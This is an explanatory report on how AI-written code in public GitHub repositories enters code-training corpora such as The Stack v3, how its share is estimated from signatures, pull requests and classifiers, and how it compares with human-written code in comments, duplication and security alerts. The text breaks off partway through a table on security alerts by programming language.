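# AI-written code in public repositories: its effects on model training and on coding benchmarks

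## How public code reaches training corpora and benchmarks

A public code repository is an online project folder that anyone can read, and GitHub is the largest host. Companies and research groups copy this code in bulk to train language models, the systems behind AI coding tools. Those tools now write some of the code in the same repositories, so each new copy includes code that earlier models produced. Researchers also build tests of coding ability from public repositories, so training and test material often come from the same place.

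A repository holds a project's files and a record of how they changed. Each entry in the record is a commit, a set of changes that a developer saves with their name, the date and a short message. Most projects have several parallel lines of work, or branches, and the default branch usually holds the current version. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes pull requests as usually going through several rounds of review and further changes before the merge.

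Coding agents can take the same route. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human input. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of agents' pull requests, gives an example from GitHub Copilot. The agent received an issue (a written report of a fault or a request), wrote a change and opened a pull request. A human reviewer commented, and the agent responded with a second commit. Code like this is AI-written, meaning that a language model produced most of its text, whether or not a person reviewed it.

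### Training and testing a code model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a training corpus, the collection of text and code that its developers chose. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training models to complete code in Pharo, a little-used programming language. It used a pretraining dataset to teach the models Pharo's syntax and structure, and a fine-tuning dataset to adapt them to realistic completion tasks.

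Developers measure the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with automatic scoring. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 problems. Each gives the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a scoring program runs tests on it. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single generated attempt. Evaluators who want a steadier figure draw several attempts per problem and average the success rates. With N problems, and cᵢ correct attempts out of nᵢ on problem i:

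pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / nᵢ)

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, report that a one-billion-parameter model scored 46.34 per cent on HumanEval, or 76 of 164 problems. Each problem is worth about 0.6 of a point, so ten memorised answers could raise a score by about six points.

Other benchmarks take whole tasks from real projects. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 repositories. Each consists of a GitHub issue, the repository as it stood at the time, and the fix that the maintainers merged (Chopra, 2026, *Git History Is a Pangenome*). Both the issue and the fix were public before the benchmark existed.

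### One file's route into The Stack v3

Suppose an AI agent writes a file called dates.py for a small, MIT-licensed public project in June 2025, and the owner merges it. *The Stack v3*, an open corpus of source code that Hugging Face released in July 2026, shows what can happen to the file next.

Hugging Face first combined two lists of repositories, GH Archive, which logs public events on GitHub, and the 18 May 2025 catalogue of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. A crawler then downloaded one snapshot of each repository, the default branch at its latest commit. It skipped forks (copies of other people's repositories) with fewer than five stars (GitHub users' marks of approval). The crawl ended on 7 August 2025 with 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion file entries. The corpus has no contents for 28.3 billion of those entries because the files were binary, larger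 than 5 MB or in no language that the software recognised.

The list of repositories is probably incomplete. Projects that began after 18 May 2025 could enter it only through GH Archive, and Vargas and Nesbit (2026) estimate in *How much should you trust your OSS data?* that the archive has captured only about half of GitHub's events since 2025. A busy project would still have left some trace there, but a small new one might not have. The corpus may therefore underrepresent new projects from the weeks when agents were spreading.

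If the project is on the list, dates.py enters the corpus because the owner merged it. If the owner had rejected the pull request, the file would have stayed on a side branch, which the crawler did not collect. Merging is therefore a loose acceptance filter (a rule that decides which generated code enters the next training set). *AIDev* includes 33,596 agent pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 24.2 per cent of them received a formal review, and 39.7 per cent received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Those figures somewhat understate human checking, because they miss developers who run an agent under their own account and read the result without commenting.

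Next, a program called ScanCode looks for licence texts in files such as LICENSE or README, and Hugging Face applies what it finds to every file in the same part of the folder tree. Hugging Face keeps files that have a permissive licence or no licence, and removes the rest. The MIT licence is permissive, so dates.py stays.

Hugging Face then removes near-duplicates, a step that the makers of the first version, in *The Stack* (2022), judged important for competitive scores on benchmarks that ask for code from a description. The software cuts each file into overlapping runs of five tokens. For two files with sets of runs A and B, it estimates the Jaccard similarity:

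J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two files is the number of runs that both contain, divided by the number that either contains. Comparing billions of files pair by pair would take too long, so the software estimates similarity from a short numerical signature of each file, a technique called MinHash. Files with an estimated similarity of 0.7 or more go into one group. Two files with 100 distinct runs each would have to share at least 83 of them to reach a similarity of 0.7. The training set keeps one file per group, from the repository with the most stars. Ties go to the repository with more forks, then to one with a permissive licence, then to the older one.

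Deduplication compares the wording of code and ignores what the code does. If an agent has written nearly the same dates.py for a thousand projects, deduplication should leave one copy, but it may leave many if the variable names differ.

The next quality rules mostly concern a file's form. Hugging Face drops files in which letters make up less than 25 per cent of the characters, files of more than 100,000 lines and, for most languages, files whose lines average more than 100 characters or include one longer than 1,000. Another program replaces e-mail addresses, passwords, access keys and personal names with placeholders. None of these steps removes an ordinary AI-written file. The resulting training set holds 15.9 terabytes of code, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, from 173 million repositories.

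Hugging Face puts that at roughly nine times the size of version 2's training set, which had a 2023 cutoff. New code accounts for only part of the growth. The education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* that the team also found a bug in version 2 that had discarded more files than intended.

The cutoff dates matter more than the size, because Version 3 is the first in the series that could include agents' work in quantity. Version 2 already held some code that people wrote with AI help, since GitHub Copilot had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers by January 2024. But the agent pull requests in the *AIDev* subset run from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, entirely between the two cutoffs. The supply has grown since then, and GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports that commits reached a new high "as developers build with agents".

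### Authorship in the pipeline

None of the documented steps checks for AI-written code. The metadata Hugging Face publishes for each file include its path, language, licence, time stamp and duplicate group, but no field for AI authorship. The documentation describes the code as "written by GitHub users whose repositories were public at crawl time".

GitHub did hold better provenance (evidence of who or what wrote a piece of code, and when). Li, Zhang and Hassan explain in the earlier *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) that they found agents' pull requests by searching for traces such as branch names that begin with "codex/" or "cursor/", the bot account of the agent Devin, and the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". All of these are stored outside the text of the file, so a snapshot without commit history doesn't include them. But Hugging Face records which commit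 each snapshot came from, so a researcher could look for them on GitHub.

A snapshot also hides mixed authorship. Chopra gives the example of a file that developers have edited 30 times in five years. A snapshot corpus contains the file once, while a corpus built from commit history contains it 30 times, or 60 if it stores each change as a before-and-after pair. If a person made half of those edits and an agent made the other half, the snapshot shows only the combined text, not who wrote which part. Such a file is AI-assisted code, which mixes human and model edits and so has no sole author.

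One of Hugging Face's quality rules drops files that carry "auto-generation" markers in their first five lines. The rule comes from version 2, where Lozhkov and colleagues list five phrases, including "auto-generated" and "this file is generated". It was meant for a much older kind of file, produced mechanically from a template or specification by tools that often put a warning at the top so that nobody edits the output by hand. For *StarCoder* (2023), an earlier model in the series, annotators checked whether sample files looked like normal human code as opposed to text, data or "a single long line of autogenerated code". A language model's output looks like normal human code, and the rule would exclude it only if someone had added a comment with one of the phrases.

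Tu and colleagues, who built a separate corpus from GitHub downloads up to October 2025, use a similar rule with similar limits. Their software checks only 60 of their 160 file types, searching the first 1,000 characters for markers such as "do not edit" and "generated by". It removed about 137 million records, under 2 per cent of the total. The "generated by" marker would also happen to catch a file whose first line credits a chatbot. In a later selection step, they tell an AI classifier to exclude "code not written by humans", but the examples they give are database migrations and the output of template tools.

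The rule that came closest to filtering out AI-written code applied to pull requests. StarCoder2's training data included the text of pull requests as well as source files, and Lozhkov and colleagues removed the pull requests that bots had opened. Today this rule would remove those from Copilot and Devin, which work through bot accounts, but keep those from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which use the account of the developer who launched them. The rule did not apply to source files, and The Stack v3 contains no pull requests.

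### Incidental and deliberate machine-written data

A crawl picks up AI-written code incidentally, and nobody knows how much of it there is. Synthetic data, by contrast, is code or text that developers deliberately generate with a model for training. They know which model wrote it and what instructions it was given, and they can discard anything that fails a check.

Many training mixes contain both repository code and synthetic data. Tu and colleagues use one tier of filtered repository files and another of about 150 billion tokens of programming exercises that a model wrote from selected files. Adding the exercises raised pass@1. The mix in *OctoLong* (2026) combines repository code from The Stack v2 with CraneCode, a set of synthetic code samples. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training on Nvidia's Nemotron code collections, which contain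 repository code and synthetic data derived from it, such as rewritten programs, code reviews and translations into other programming languages.

The labels in these mixes can mislead. Tu and colleagues call their repository tier "natural" code, and the Nemotron collections use the label "actual". Both labels mean that a file came from a repository, not that a person wrote it, and files from 2025 may be AI-written. Comparing "natural" with synthetic code is therefore not a clean comparison of human-written with AI-written code. Results about synthetic data also do not carry over directly to incidental AI-written code, because the model that wrote it is unknown and the code may never have passed a test.

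### Two possible effects

Benchmark scores can lose their meaning in two ways. The first is benchmark contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A fix that maintainers merged years ago is still in the project's code unless later edits have replaced it, so a fresh snapshot of a SWE-bench repository is likely to contain many of the answers. People also post solutions to HumanEval and similar exercises. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files that contained descriptions or solutions from HumanEval and from MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Hugging Face lists no such step for The Stack v3, which leaves the filtering to whoever trains on it. The second way, which can occur without contamination, is that a model wrote the benchmark's problems or tests, or grades the answers, and its errors carry over into the scores.

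AI-written code may also affect the models trained on it. If earlier models favoured certain libraries or repeated certain mistakes, later ones may learn to do the same and pass these patterns on through their own output. The extreme case is model collapse, in which models trained over generations on model output lose rare patterns and make more errors. The idea that AI-written code in training data makes later models worse is a hypothesis to test, though some writers call such code "pollution". Some of this code is correct and useful and has passed its project's tests, and a model may learn as much from it as from code written by a person.

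## Counts of AI-written code in public repositories

Published figures for AI's share of the work on GitHub in 2026 run from under 1 per cent to more than 40 per cent, mostly because people count different things. Some count projects that use a coding agent, while others count commits that an agent signed or functions that look machine-written. Nobody has directly measured the share of all public code that AI wrote, which is what a developer assembling a training corpus would want to know.

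### Signatures and instruction files

Developers commit suggestions from code-completion tools under their own names, and nothing in the repository shows where the code came from. Coding agents are easier to detect because of their co-author lines, and projects that use them often keep a file of instructions for them, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces like these, using rules they wrote for more than 50 agents.

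On 21 February 2026, 12.08 per cent of the projects contained an agent's configuration or instruction file. Robbes and colleagues report agent traces in the commits of "a further 11.51%", which seems to mean 11.51 per cent of the remaining projects, since that gives their total:

12.08% + (11.51% × 87.92%) = 22.20%

The high estimate was 28.66 per cent. By the end of May, about three months later, the range had risen by more than nine points, to between 31.63 and 38.23 per cent. Younger projects were more likely to use agents, but large, mature projects had adopted them about as often as small ones.

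These are shares of projects, and a project counts once whether an agent wrote one commit or nearly all of them. Shares of commits are much lower. One count covers the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used packages in sixteen registries (catalogues, such as npm and PyPI, from which programmers download shared libraries). These repositories received 308,354 commits in the first half of 2026, excluding merges, and 4.13 per cent of those commits carried an explicit sign of AI involvement: an agent named as author, an AI co-author, an "Assisted-By" line naming an AI tool, or a tool's own signature.

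The analyst firm RedMonk looked at fifteen large projects over the same six months and put the share below 1 per cent. The difference comes more from the choice of projects than from the signs counted. RedMonk picked projects with many contributors and deliberately leaned towards the language C, while the package list includes many smaller, newer repositories that companies run. RedMonk counted only agent authors and AI co-authors, but counting all four signs still gives only 1.05 per cent of commits to its fifteen projects. Counting only RedMonk's two signs gives 3.57 per cent of commits to the heavily used packages.

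Marked commits are also unevenly spread. Over the year to 29 July 2026, ten repositories accounted for 40.8 per cent of the marked commits in the package set, and the median active repository had none. A single company can therefore strongly affect the figure for a whole programming community. Packages for Microsoft's .NET platform had the highest share of marked commits of any large group, at 6.84 per cent, but 95.6 per cent of those commits came from repositories under Microsoft's accounts. Without those accounts, the share falls to 0.88 per cent.

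In the same set of packages, the share with signs of AI use is much higher when counted by repository than by commit. Over the full year, 2.93 per cent of commits carried a mark, but 687 of the 3,533 active repositories, or 19 per cent, had at least one marked commit. The repository figure is not far from the 22.20 per cent of projects that Robbes and colleagues found in their broader sample.

All of these counts are lower bounds on AI involvement. Robbes and colleagues point out that users can switch off every trace that agents leave in commits, and Claude Code has a setting for this. Some traces disappear by accident, because many maintainers "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one, which can remove the co-author lines. Code that someone copies from a chatbot has no such traces.

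The share of lines is harder to bound. A co-author line does not show how much of a commit the agent wrote, so some marked commits contain code that is only AI-assisted. But Robbes and colleagues found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than commits by people alone. So 4 per cent of commits could account for more than 4 per cent of the lines changed, even without counting unmarked work.

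Growth in traces does not always mean growth in use. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which draws on a daily index of agents' public output, the code editor Cursor's signature appeared on almost no commits before February 2026 and then on about a million a month through the spring, after its makers changed how it records attribution. Cursor's users had been committing its code all along. Traces can also drop without a drop in use. OpenAI's Codex briefly seemed to vanish from the index when a signal that Amplifying relied on went out of use in November 2025.

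### Agents' share of pull requests

Pull requests give higher percentages than commits. In its latest sample, on 10 June 2026, Amplifying checked the 600 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found an agent's mark on 21 per cent. Claude Code alone accounted for 18 per cent. If the 600 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about three points either way. But they came from only two short windows, so the hour of day or a few busy accounts could have shifted the result by more than that.

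Another 19 per cent of the sample came from dependency bots, much simpler programs that open a pull request whenever a library has a new version. If their pull requests are excluded, the agents' share is 26 per cent.

In Amplifying's broader count, which covers 32 programming languages over the whole of July 2026, the agents' share was 22 per cent. The share was highest in Swift, the main language for iPhone apps, at 37.6 per cent, and lowest in Ruby, at 8.9 per cent. A corpus weighted towards certain languages could therefore contain a much higher or lower share of agent code than 22 per cent.

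GitHub can see private repositories and signals that outsiders cannot. It reports that more than 40 per cent of pull requests in September 2026 started with an agent's first draft, up from 17 per cent in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that this covers only agents that GitHub could detect, and that GitHub treats it as a minimum. Amplifying's 22 per cent for July falls between GitHub's two figures, as expected if public and private projects adopted agents at a similar pace.

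The September share amounts to 110 million pull requests, about six times the number in March. These rounded figures imply that March had about 18 million agent pull requests out of some 108 million, leaving 90 million with no detected agent. September had at most 275 million in total, leaving up to 165 million with no detected agent. So pull requests without a detected agent also grew a great deal in six months. The published totals are consistent with people opening more of their own, perhaps with AI help that stopped short of an agent, or with GitHub missing many agents.

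Most agents' pull requests are merged, so crawlers can collect their code. Amplifying reports recent merge rates of 92 per cent for Claude Code, 87.5 per cent for Codex and 68.4 per cent for GitHub Copilot. Nobody has published a comparison of how many lines agents' pull requests add and how many others add. Rojas reports that 87 per cent of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, against 79 per cent of the others, so agents' pull requests may be somewhat bigger.

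### Estimates from the code itself

Another approach is to train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on examples of human-written and AI-written code, then run it on code of unknown origin. Because this method uses the code itself rather than signatures, it can detect the output of completion tools and chatbots, which counts based on signatures miss.

In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti and colleagues applied a classifier for AI-written code to more than 30 million Python contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. They estimate that AI wrote nearly 30 per cent of the Python functions that developers in the United States contributed at the end of 2024, up from about 5 per cent in 2022. The share was lower in other countries, and less than half as high in China.

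That is far above the 4.13 per cent share of marked commits in heavily used packages a year and a half later, but the two figures need not conflict. Coding agents had barely appeared by the end of 2024, so most of what the classifier found must have come from tools that don't mark commits. The units also differ, since one commit can add many functions or none.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) took a similar approach to commits from the top 1,000 GitHub repositories. It found AI-written code mostly in tests, documentation, refactoring and the glue code that connects components, and much less in core logic. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a single percentage for a corpus would obscure large differences between kinds of code. For example, AI could have written half of the recent tests but very little of the recent algorithms.

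A classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of files that it flags is not the share that AI wrote. The correction is simple if the error rates are known. Let p be the true share of AI-written files, s the share of AI-written files that the detector catches, and e the share of human-written files that it wrongly flags. The flagged share f then has two parts, correct flags and false alarms:

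f = p × s + (1 − p) × e

Solving for p gives:

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

Suppose a detector flags 20 per cent of files, catches 80 per cent of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of human-written ones. Then:

p = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.143

The true share is about 14 per cent. Out of 1,000 files, roughly 143 are AI-written. The detector flags 114 of these and 86 of the 857 human-written files. More than two in five of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies about 90 per cent of human-written files correctly.

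The estimated share of AI-written code depends heavily on the detector's false-alarm rate. With the same 20 per cent of files flagged, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would put the true share at 20 per cent, and a rate of 15 per cent would put it below 8 per cent. If the detector wrongly flagged 20 per cent of human-written files, the result would be consistent with no AI-written code. Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector on code from before 2020, where nearly every flag must be a false alarm. But programming style has changed since then, so the rate may be different for new code.

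Uncorrected figures can also understate how fast the share of AI-written code is growing. With the error rates in the example, a rise in the flagged share from 12 to 20 per cent corresponds to a rise in the corrected share from about 3 to 14 per cent.

The formula also works for signatures. They produce few false alarms, so e is close to zero and p is roughly f / s. If people marked half of the commits that involved AI, the 4.13 per cent found in heavily used packages would correspond to a true share of about 8 per cent, or about 21 per cent if they marked one in five. Nobody has a good estimate of s for signatures, so these counts give only a lower bound.

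The main figures compare as follows.

| What was counted | Where and when | Share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with any agent trace | 128,018 GitHub projects, February 2026 (Robbes and colleagues) | 22.20–28.66% | How much the agent wrote |
| Commits with an AI mark | Heavily used packages, first half of 2026 | 4.13% | Unmarked AI use; size of commits |
| Commits with an AI mark | RedMonk's fifteen projects, first half of 2026 | 1.05% | The same, in a narrower sample |
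| Pull requests with an agent's mark | Public GitHub, 32 languages, July 2026 (Amplifying) | 22% | Unmarked AI use; commits made without a pull request |
| Pull requests that an agent drafted | Public and private GitHub, September 2026 (Rojas) | Over 40% | Undetected agents; later human edits |
| Python functions that a classifier attributed to AI | Developers in the United States, end of 2024 (Daniotti and colleagues) | Nearly 30% | Other languages; everything since 2024 |

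### GitHub's 7.4 billion monthly commits

The largest figures cited are totals of activity on GitHub. GitHub engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the September 2025 total, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* describes the rise as sixfold and links it to AI.

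In late August, the agents for which Amplifying gives weekly commit figures signed about 3 million public commits a week, 2.5 million of them from Claude Code. That is about 13 million a month, or one for every 570 commits in GitHub's September total.

Private repositories explain much of the gap. EconoTimes notes that GitHub's activity totals generally include them. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that 81.5 per cent of contributions in 2025 went to private repositories, although 63 per cent of GitHub's 630 million repositories were public. If public repositories still received the other 18.5 per cent, they would have had about 1.4 billion commits in September 2026.

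The real number of public commits may be much lower. GitHub counted 2.5 billion contributions to public open-source projects in the twelve months to September 2026, against 34.3 billion commits of all kinds. Contributions are not quite the same as commits, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the public share is closer to 7 per cent, or about 540 million commits in September. The 13 million signed commits are between 1 and 2.4 per cent of the public total, depending on which of the two estimates is used.

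The counts of pull requests are easier to reconcile. The six largest agents in Amplifying's index were opening about 820,000 marked public pull requests a week in August, or 3.6 million a month. GitHub's figure for September was 110 million. If 7 per cent of those were public, the public total would be about 8 million, roughly twice Amplifying's count. Growth between August and September and undetected agents could account for the difference.

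Agents also make many commits for each piece of work, which inflates commit totals more than other measures. Replit's agent saves a checkpoint commit after every prompt and never opens a pull request. Amplifying counted 25 signed Claude Code commits for each Claude Code pull request, compared with about two for Copilot. This ratio is not a clean measure of commits per task, because some of those Claude Code commits never went into a pull request. Still, a developer who switches from typing code to prompting may well produce many more commits for the same feature. Tom's Hardware reports that merged pull requests grew fourfold while commits grew sixfold.

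Some of the apparent growth comes from changes in counting. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* gives a total of 986 million for that year and calls it both "pushes" and "commits", though a push is an upload to GitHub that may carry several commits. GitHub's 2026 report gives 12.9 billion commits for the year to September 2025, thirteen times the earlier figure. The 34.3 billion commits of the following year are about 2.7 times the newer figure, but look like a 35-fold increase when compared with the older one.

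In early April 2026, GitHub was receiving 275 million commits a week, a pace of 14 billion a year. That was only about a tenth above the 2025 average of 248 million a week, or 12.9 billion for the year, and the steep climb had not begun. A comparison that spread widely that spring had the same mismatch, because it set the 14 billion against the "1 billion" of 2025. EconoTimes reports that GitHub saw activity pick up around June, as models and agent tools improved, and did not attribute the increase to any one cause.

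Even the figures from late 2026 are hard to reconcile. Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reported in August that monthly commits had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. If monthly commits were at about April's level before then and rose steadily afterward, the year to September would total around 26 billion, even with 7.38 billion in the last month, but GitHub's total is 34.3 billion. The August and October figures probably use different definitions, so a growth rate that mixes them is unreliable.

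The growth is still real. Merged pull requests reached 1.3 billion in the year to September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier, and GitHub had to add much more computing capacity. But commit totals include commits by people, agents and ordinary scripts, so they cannot be used to determine what share of the code AI wrote.

### New code and accumulated code

The Stack v3, the newest large open corpus, stopped collecting on 7 August 2025, before most of the increase in AI-marked code. The share of commits to the heavily used packages that carried an AI mark rose from 0.48 per cent that month to 5.32 per cent in July 2026. Claude Code opened about 7,700 marked public pull requests a week in September 2025 and 514,000 a week by mid-August 2026. Better labelling may explain part of that 67-fold increase, but is unlikely to explain all of it. GitHub's record year, with 34.3 billion commits,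 also came entirely after the crawl.

Robbes and colleagues date the rapid spread of agents from March 2025, so The Stack v3 includes code from about the first five months of that spread. The corpus probably contains much more code from completion tools and chatbots than from agents, because those tools were already common among the Python developers that Daniotti and colleagues studied.

A corpus also holds code from many earlier years, and this dilutes whatever AI wrote recently. Let w be the fraction of the corpus that dates from the latest year, a the AI-written share of that year's code, and b the AI-written share of everything older. The share for the whole corpus is:

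w × a + (1 − w) × b

No one has published w for public code, but repository counts allow a rough estimate. GitHub reported that developers were creating more than 230 repositories a minute in 2025, which comes to about 121 million a year, or 19 per cent of the 630 million then on the site. If code followed the same proportion, about a fifth of the code in an August 2025 corpus would have been less than a year old.

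A high estimate of the AI-written share is about 9 per cent. This assumes that AI wrote 30 per cent of that recent code, as if every country and language matched Python in the United States, and 4 per cent of the older code. A low estimate, counting only what agents had signed, is 0.1 per cent, based on the August 2025 rate of about half a per cent of commits. The high estimate is likely to be closer to the true share for AI-written code of all kinds, because signatures miss nearly everything from before 2025. It is still probably too high, since the share was lower in most other countries.

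AI-written code might make up about 6 to 18 per cent of a corpus collected in late 2026. Public open-source contributions more than doubled in the year to September. If the amount of new code also doubled, code from that year would make up about 29 per cent of the corpus. AI's share of that year's code might be anywhere from 22 per cent, as in Amplifying's count of public pull requests for July, to the 40 per cent that GitHub reported for September. The range for the whole corpus combines these figures with the low and high estimates of AI's share of the older code.

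These ranges illustrate the effect of dilution and are not measurements. They are calculated as if a share of pull requests were a share of code, but an agent's pull request may replace old lines as well as add new ones. If July's share of marked commits, 5.32 per cent, were the better guide to AI's share of new code, the late-2026 figure would be under 2 per cent. Deduplication could raise or lower that figure, depending on whether agents' code is more repetitive than people's. Developers who train mainly on recent code, to teach a model current libraries and language versions, get an AI share much closer to that of new code than to that of the archive.

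## Comparisons of AI-written and human-written code

As AI writes more of the code in public repositories, training data will probably contain more comments and longer names, and perhaps more functions that duplicate what a project's existing code can do. Program structure will look much the same. Comments and names are mostly matters of style because they don't change how the program runs. The studies have conflicting findings on bugs, security flaws and poor reuse, which matter more because a model that learns to reproduce them will write worse programs.

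### Matching AI-written functions with human ones

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, identified AI-written code through developers' own comments. They searched GitHub for phrases naming any of 11 tools, such as "by ChatGPT", and discarded comments that mentioned a tool for some other reason. This left 19,816 files from before 2026.

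A developer's comment may credit ChatGPT with only one function in a long file, so Mao and colleagues worked out how much of the file each comment covered. A comment directly above a function usually applies to that function, and one at the top of a file usually applies to everything below it. They checked samples by hand and judged the coverage they had assigned to be correct for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files.

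For each AI-written piece, they then looked for one or two human-written pieces of similar length, in the same language and repository and if possible the same folder. The human code had to predate the repository's first known AI commit and come from a stable period, when the project was near its final size and no longer growing or shrinking much. They found matches for 36,855 functions and similar units, and for 7,471 whole files.

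In a sample this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Mao and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's d, which measures a gap against the normal spread of the values:

d = (mean for AI-written code − mean for human-written code) / standard deviation

AI-written and human-written code differed very little or not at all on most of 77 measures, which included length, nesting and the number of branches. One of the more notable differences was in C++ classes, where human-written code had deeper inheritance (classes built on other classes), with d = −0.223. If the values were normally distributed, a random human-written class would have deeper inheritance than a random AI-written one about 56 times in 100. The difference was smaller for Python classes and not significant for Java classes.

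Earlier laboratory studies of models' raw answers to set tasks had found larger gaps. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers choose and rework AI output until it fits the surrounding code. If so, the AI-written code that a crawler collects is closer to human code than a model's raw output is.

### Comments, names and variety

AI-written files in the matched set had more comments, but this depends on the tool. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared the 33,596 agent pull requests from *AIDev* with 4,027 human ones. Comments made up 7.6 per cent of the added lines in the median Claude Code pull request and 6.5 per cent in the median Copilot one. The medians for Codex, Devin and human developers were all zero. If developers switch from one agent to another, the share of comments in future training data could therefore change. Extra comments might help a model connect descriptions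 with code, or just teach it to write more comments, but none of these comparisons involved training a model to test this.

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) studied repositories created between 2015 and September 2025 in six programming languages. Newer repositories had less varied naming styles, with marked declines in variety around 2023–2024 in several languages. Repositories with detected AI commits tended to use longer names. *code_transformed* (2025), which covers 22,074 repositories linked to research papers, also found naming habits shifting towards those that models tend to use. These changes coincide with the spread of AI tools, but the timing alone can't rule out other causes.

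*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that entries to Kaggle's machine-learning competitions had become more uniform in syntax, while their approaches to the problems stayed diverse. In *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Functions became less similar to one another in the Java projects, and their similarity did not change significantly in the Python projects. The 2026 versions also had a lower density of code smells, which are warning signs of poor design. However, most of the code in these projects may be old, and the similarity scores only compare functions within a project, so separate projects could still be growing more alike.

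Variety also depends on how many models contribute. *DivAlgo* (2026) scored sets of solutions by roughly how many distinct algorithms they contained. The most varied single model scored 4.84, and a pool drawn from 24 models scored 6.69. A model repeatedly prompted for different solutions scored 8.83. So a corpus with code from many models may keep more rare approaches than one dominated by a single popular tool. The loss of rare approaches is the main concern in theories of model collapse.

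### Copying and reinvention

In the matched set, Mao and colleagues counted 27.57 per cent of human-written lines as duplicated, against 14.29 per cent of AI-written lines. Nearly all of the difference came from duplication across files. The human set was larger, which makes duplicates more likely, but the difference remained when they kept only one human match for each AI-written piece.

Their software looks for repeated text, so it misses a new function that does an old function's job in different words. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for exactly that. They used a model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the function does. For each pull request P, they compared every new function f with every function g already in the project and kept the highest similarity:

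redundancy(P) = max over f and g of cos(v(f), v(g))

The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. The gap is large, but it comes from 617 pull requests in a single repository, crewAI. The score is also biased toward pull requests with more new functions, because it keeps only the highest match and each function adds another chance of a high one. The low averages suggest that many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If agents added functions more often than people, their average would be higher even if they reused existing code equally well.

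The two results are compatible, since people may copy and paste code where agents write equivalent code from scratch. Reworded copies survive deduplication, so a model could train on many solutions to the same small task and learn to write a new helper function when it should call an existing one.

Code review may not catch problems in code written by AI agents. Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on review comments from 3,858 Python pull requests and found less anger and disgust towards agents' work than towards people's. The classifier was trained on general English, so it may misread technical remarks. The two groups were close on ordinary measures. Agents added an average of 23.8 lines of code per changed file, and people added 23.0.

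### Kinds of files

The detector used in *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) flagged 38.64 per cent of documentation files, 34.45 per cent of core logic, 22.31 per cent of tests and 9.65 per cent of configuration and data files as AI-written. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that AI-written code is concentrated outside core logic, because only documentation had a higher AI share than core logic.

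The detector is too inaccurate to settle the matter. On a test set that was half AI-written, it was right 71.8 per cent of the time, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of human-written files. At that rate, it should have flagged more tests and configuration files than it did, even if people had written all of them. Its error rate must therefore differ between kinds of file, so the ranking may reflect those differences more than how developers use AI. The detector also attributed 60 to 68 per cent of contributions in 2022 to AI, whereas Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 5 per cent of Python functions in the United States that year.

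### Security flaws

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, ran CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of fault, on files that credited an AI tool. They found 4,241 recognised security weaknesses, spread across 861 of the 7,117 files (12.1 per cent). The rate was 16 to 18.5 per cent for Python, depending on the tool, and about 9 per cent for JavaScript. The study included no human-written files for comparison, so it does not show whether AI writes less secure code than people do. They also counted everything below the crediting comment as AI-written. The median distance from that comment to the first security finding was 43 lines, so a person may have written some of the faulty code.

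Mao and colleagues used the same program on their matched set, and AI-written code did better overall, with 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines against 13.56 for human-written code. It also had fewer hardcoded passwords and keys. But the most common alerts concern unused code, which made up 44.6 per cent of the AI total and 51.0 per cent of the human total. If those are shares of all alerts, leaving them out narrows the gap to about 5.6 against 6.6 per 1,000 lines. High-risk alerts were almost equally common, at 0.514 for AI-written code and 0.52 for human-written code.

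The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Language | All alerts per 1,000 lines, AI compared with human | High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines, AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| C | More | More |
| C#, JavaScript | Similar | More |
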